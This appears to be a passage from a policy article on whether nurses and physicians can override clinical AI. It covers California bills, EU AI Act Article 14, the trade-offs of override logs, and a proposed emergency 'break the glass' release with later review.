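Part of the coalition's letter attacked disclosure rules that legislators removed before the final vote, according to the bill's history at CalMatters. Those rules would have let staff ask for a list of the clinical AI in use and a summary of how each system generates its outputs. Sarah Rahman, a physician who oversees clinical software at an Oakland hospital, had told Capitol Weekly that she agreed with the bill's aim but worried about the paperwork if low-risk and high-risk tools were treated alike. Dropping the rules addressed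 much of her concern, but it also removed the part of the bill that would have helped Comsti's nurses check a tool.

Physicians' organisations were less consistent. The California Medical Association opposed AB 2575 and stayed neutral on AB 1979 after its author narrowed it. Six weeks after the veto, the American Medical Association voted to seek legal protection for physicians who decline to follow AI. A difference in who would be protected may partly explain this. The national policy would protect physicians from liability, whereas AB 2575 would have protected employees, many of them nurses who carry out physicians' orders, from their employers.

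Holland & Knight reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He supported the bill's goals and asked legislators to try again.

The first objection is sound, although the test would have hurt nurses more than hospitals. An employer can nearly always find another reason for the punishment, such as two late arrivals. The federal bill's test, which requires only that the override contributed to the punishment, would work better. The second objection is only partly right. The bill expressly excused the commissioner from deciding whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claims that it fired a nurse for dangerous practice, the commissioner can't easily tell whether that is a pretext without some idea of whether her practice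 was dangerous. Legislators could solve this by having independent clinicians advise the commissioner.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of nine union-backed AI bills. One of them, SB 947, will give nurses back a little of the power they lost. From July 2027, California employers can't discipline or dismiss someone based only on the output of automated software. They will need other evidence, such as a supervisor's review.

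### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union puts the first duty on the developer. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes most AI that needs outside review as a medical device. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
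- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the hospital to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this binds medical devices yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the start date for them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Emergency triage systems, which the Act lists separately, come under the rules on 2 December 2027. Software already on the market by then is largely exempt unless its developer significantly changes the design. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices into a group of products to which Article 14 wouldn't apply directly, so even the 2028 date isn't certain.

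"Safe state" is harder to apply to software that blocks an order than to a surgical robot, which is usually safer once it stops moving. If somebody halts the software holding the ceftriaxone, the order could either go through or stay blocked, and the Act doesn't settle which is safe. The developer has to decide, and for an urgent antibiotic, releasing the order is normally safer.

### Five things an override needs

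To override the software, a clinician needs enough time, enough information to judge whether she should, and a control that works. She also needs authority over any hospital process tied to the software's output, and confidence that she won't lose her job for overriding it. If any of these is missing, the others may be useless.

| | Right to Override Act (not passed) | AB 1979 (from January 2027) | AB 2575 (vetoed) | EU AI Act (devices from August 2028) |
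| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | "Timely", undefined | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No time limit |
| Information | Training on limits and bias | Not mentioned | Removed before passage | Limits, and help interpreting outputs |
| Technical means | Implied | Implied | No | Yes |
| Authority over the protocol | Partial | Probably | Partial | Partial |
| Safety from punishment | Yes | No | Yes, if the override was the only reason | No |

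All four neglect the clinician's need for time. The nurse who noticed swollen ankles had half an hour, and her doctor was busy with a cardiac arrest. Even with a clause about independent judgment, she would have had no other doctor to turn to. Overriding also takes time. If a nurse gets 30 alerts in a shift, overrides half of them and has to spend four minutes justifying each override, she loses an hour and may well decide that it is quicker to obey.

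Information about an AI system often reaches the hospital's purchasing department but not the clinicians who use the system. SB 503, another California law that takes effect in January, requires developers to give hospitals documentation about training data, performance and foreseeable risks. That documentation should help a committee choose a product, but a nurse can't use it to find out which of her patient's signs set off an alert.

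The European rules on authority have a loophole, because the hospital chooses who oversees the system. In the meningitis case, the hospital could appoint the on-call pharmacist, who is competent, trained and able to release the drug, but is also covering two hospitals. A regulator could object that he lacks the necessary support, but the physician at the bedside would still have no right to override the block herself.

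Hart's case shows a flaw in the way the American legislation is drafted. He objected to the fluids in the hospital's protocol, not to the alert. If the software's output was only "possible sepsis", he did not contradict it, and the federal bill might not count his refusal as an override at all. Under AB 2575, the hospital could have argued that he had disobeyed an ordinary written policy, which the bill required workers to follow. AB 1979 fits his case better because it protects judgment whenever AI informs a patient's care, but it does not help a nurse whose employer punishes him. A better definition of override would include refusing or changing any action that the hospital has attached to the output.

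### The trouble with override logs

A hospital that records overrides can find out which of its rules are bad. If staff override a sepsis protocol for 10% of most patients but for 80% of those with kidney failure, the protocol probably needs an exception. The same records can make a good nurse look reckless. In this invented example, two nurses make exactly the same judgments about the same kinds of patient:

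| | General ward | Kidney ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts for patients without kidney failure | 90, of which she overrides 9 | 20, of which she overrides 2 |
| Alerts for patients with kidney failure | 10, of which she overrides 8 | 80, of which she overrides 64 |
| Overall override rate | 17% | 66% |

A manager who ranks staff by the bottom row will call in the nurse from the kidney ward. Once staff hear about it, some will start obeying alerts they think are wrong, and the override rate for kidney patients will fall. The hospital will then lose the evidence that its protocol is dangerous, and may even take the lower rate as a sign that staff have learned to trust the software.

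The Right to Override Act tries to prevent this by forbidding employers to share override data about an identifiable professional, or about a group small enough that its members could be identified. Hospitals could still study how the software performs. The ban has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their own care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. MeriTalk omits these exceptions when it summarizes the bill as keeping clinicians who override anonymous.

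The malpractice exception is necessary because a patient whose nurse dismissed a true alert should be able to find that out. The log may also help the nurse, if it shows that she wrote "ankles swollen, can't lie flat" at 3.10 a.m. But the exception isn't limited to the records of the patient who is suing. The patient's lawyer could ask for two years of the nurse's overrides and look for a pattern. A judge might keep most of that from the jury, since American courts generally don't allow past conduct as proof that someone acted the same way again. The request alone could still frighten the nurse's colleagues into complying with the AI.

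The rule about small groups can also hide problems. If an alert goes wrong only on night shifts in one unit, and two nurses work those shifts, the data that would reveal the problem also identify them. The bill doesn't define "sharing" either, so it isn't clear whether a hospital's IT department could pass the figures to the head of nursing. If it can't, the hospital may never notice a nurse who dismisses every alert without reading it.

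Keeping two records would reduce the conflict. The reason for an override belongs in the patient's chart, where the patient and a court can see it. A second file, without names, would group overrides by rule and type of patient so that the hospital and the developer could look for faulty software. In the United States, a 2005 federal law already shields certain safety reports from use in lawsuits but leaves the patient's own record open. Other clinicians could review a named clinician's overrides after a serious injury, or if that clinician's override rate stayed unusual after they accounted for the type of patients treated.

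The pooled file of overrides could also expose hospitals to liability. If it shows 64 overrides for kidney failure and nobody changed the protocol, the 65th patient's lawyer will want it as evidence. A hospital might prefer not to collect the data, so a law that protects the file should also require the hospital to keep it.

### An emergency override with later review

Hospitals already use a design that would have helped the woman with meningitis. In many of them, a doctor who needs a restricted patient record in an emergency can "break the glass", which means that she gives a reason, gets in at once and expects someone to check afterwards. For a blocked drug it could work like this:

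1. The physician marks the order as an emergency and gives a reason in a few words, such as "suspected meningitis".
2. The software shows her the allergy entry (a rash at age six) and releases one dose.
3. It alerts the pharmacist, who can object before the second dose.
4. Within two days, a clinician who neither placed the order nor set the rule reviews what happened.
5. If most overrides of a rule turn out to be right, the hospital has to change the rule or explain why it won't.

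The woman would have received her antibiotic a few minutes after nine. Releasing a single dose keeps the risk small and still gives the pharmacist a say in the rest of the course.

Reviewing overrides would take very little time. In the earlier example of a hard stop, clinicians overrode 24 of 100 blocks, and 20 of those overrides were unwise. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 24 would take eight hours.

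Requiring a second signature often gains nothing. Suppose a colleague has to approve each of those overrides and refuses half of the unwise ones and one in ten of those that patients need. The stop now holds back 85 unwise orders instead of 75, but it delays 1.4 needed orders on average instead of 1.

| | Harms prevented | Harms caused | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clinician can override | 75 × 0.02 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.5 | 1.0 prevented |
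| A colleague must approve | 85 × 0.02 = 1.7 | 1.4 × 0.50 = 0.7 | 1.0 prevented |

The result is very different for a drug like vecuronium, the paralysing agent that killed Charlene Murphey. Nearly every mistaken dose would do serious harm, so stopping ten more would prevent about ten serious harms for the same small increase in delay. A hospital should therefore require a second signature for a short list of such drugs, but not for most others.

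Murphey's death is also a warning about routine overrides, which RaDonda Vaught said happened every day at Vanderbilt. If staff press an emergency override button 40 times a night, they are using it for routine work, and the hospital should treat this as a fault in its software or staffing before it blames whoever pressed the button.

A protocol that starts treatment needs a pause button instead. The nurse with the worried patient would press it to hold the fluid for 15 minutes, record why, and call a second doctor if the first doesn't answer. The pause has to be limited because a patient who really has sepsis can't wait indefinitely. When it ends, the fluid shouldn't start automatically. The system should call someone more senior, who has to come to the bedside or give an order by phone.

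None of the American bills requires any of this, and the European rules come closest with their stop button. But from January, AB 1979 will require a Californian hospital to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve its clinicians' judgment. That will be difficult if its AI can hold an urgent drug overnight with no emergency release. The hospital may have an easier answer if the block comes from a fixed rule that a committee wrote. The law covers only software that infers its outputs from the data it receives, so the rule that held back the ceftriaxone might not count as AI.
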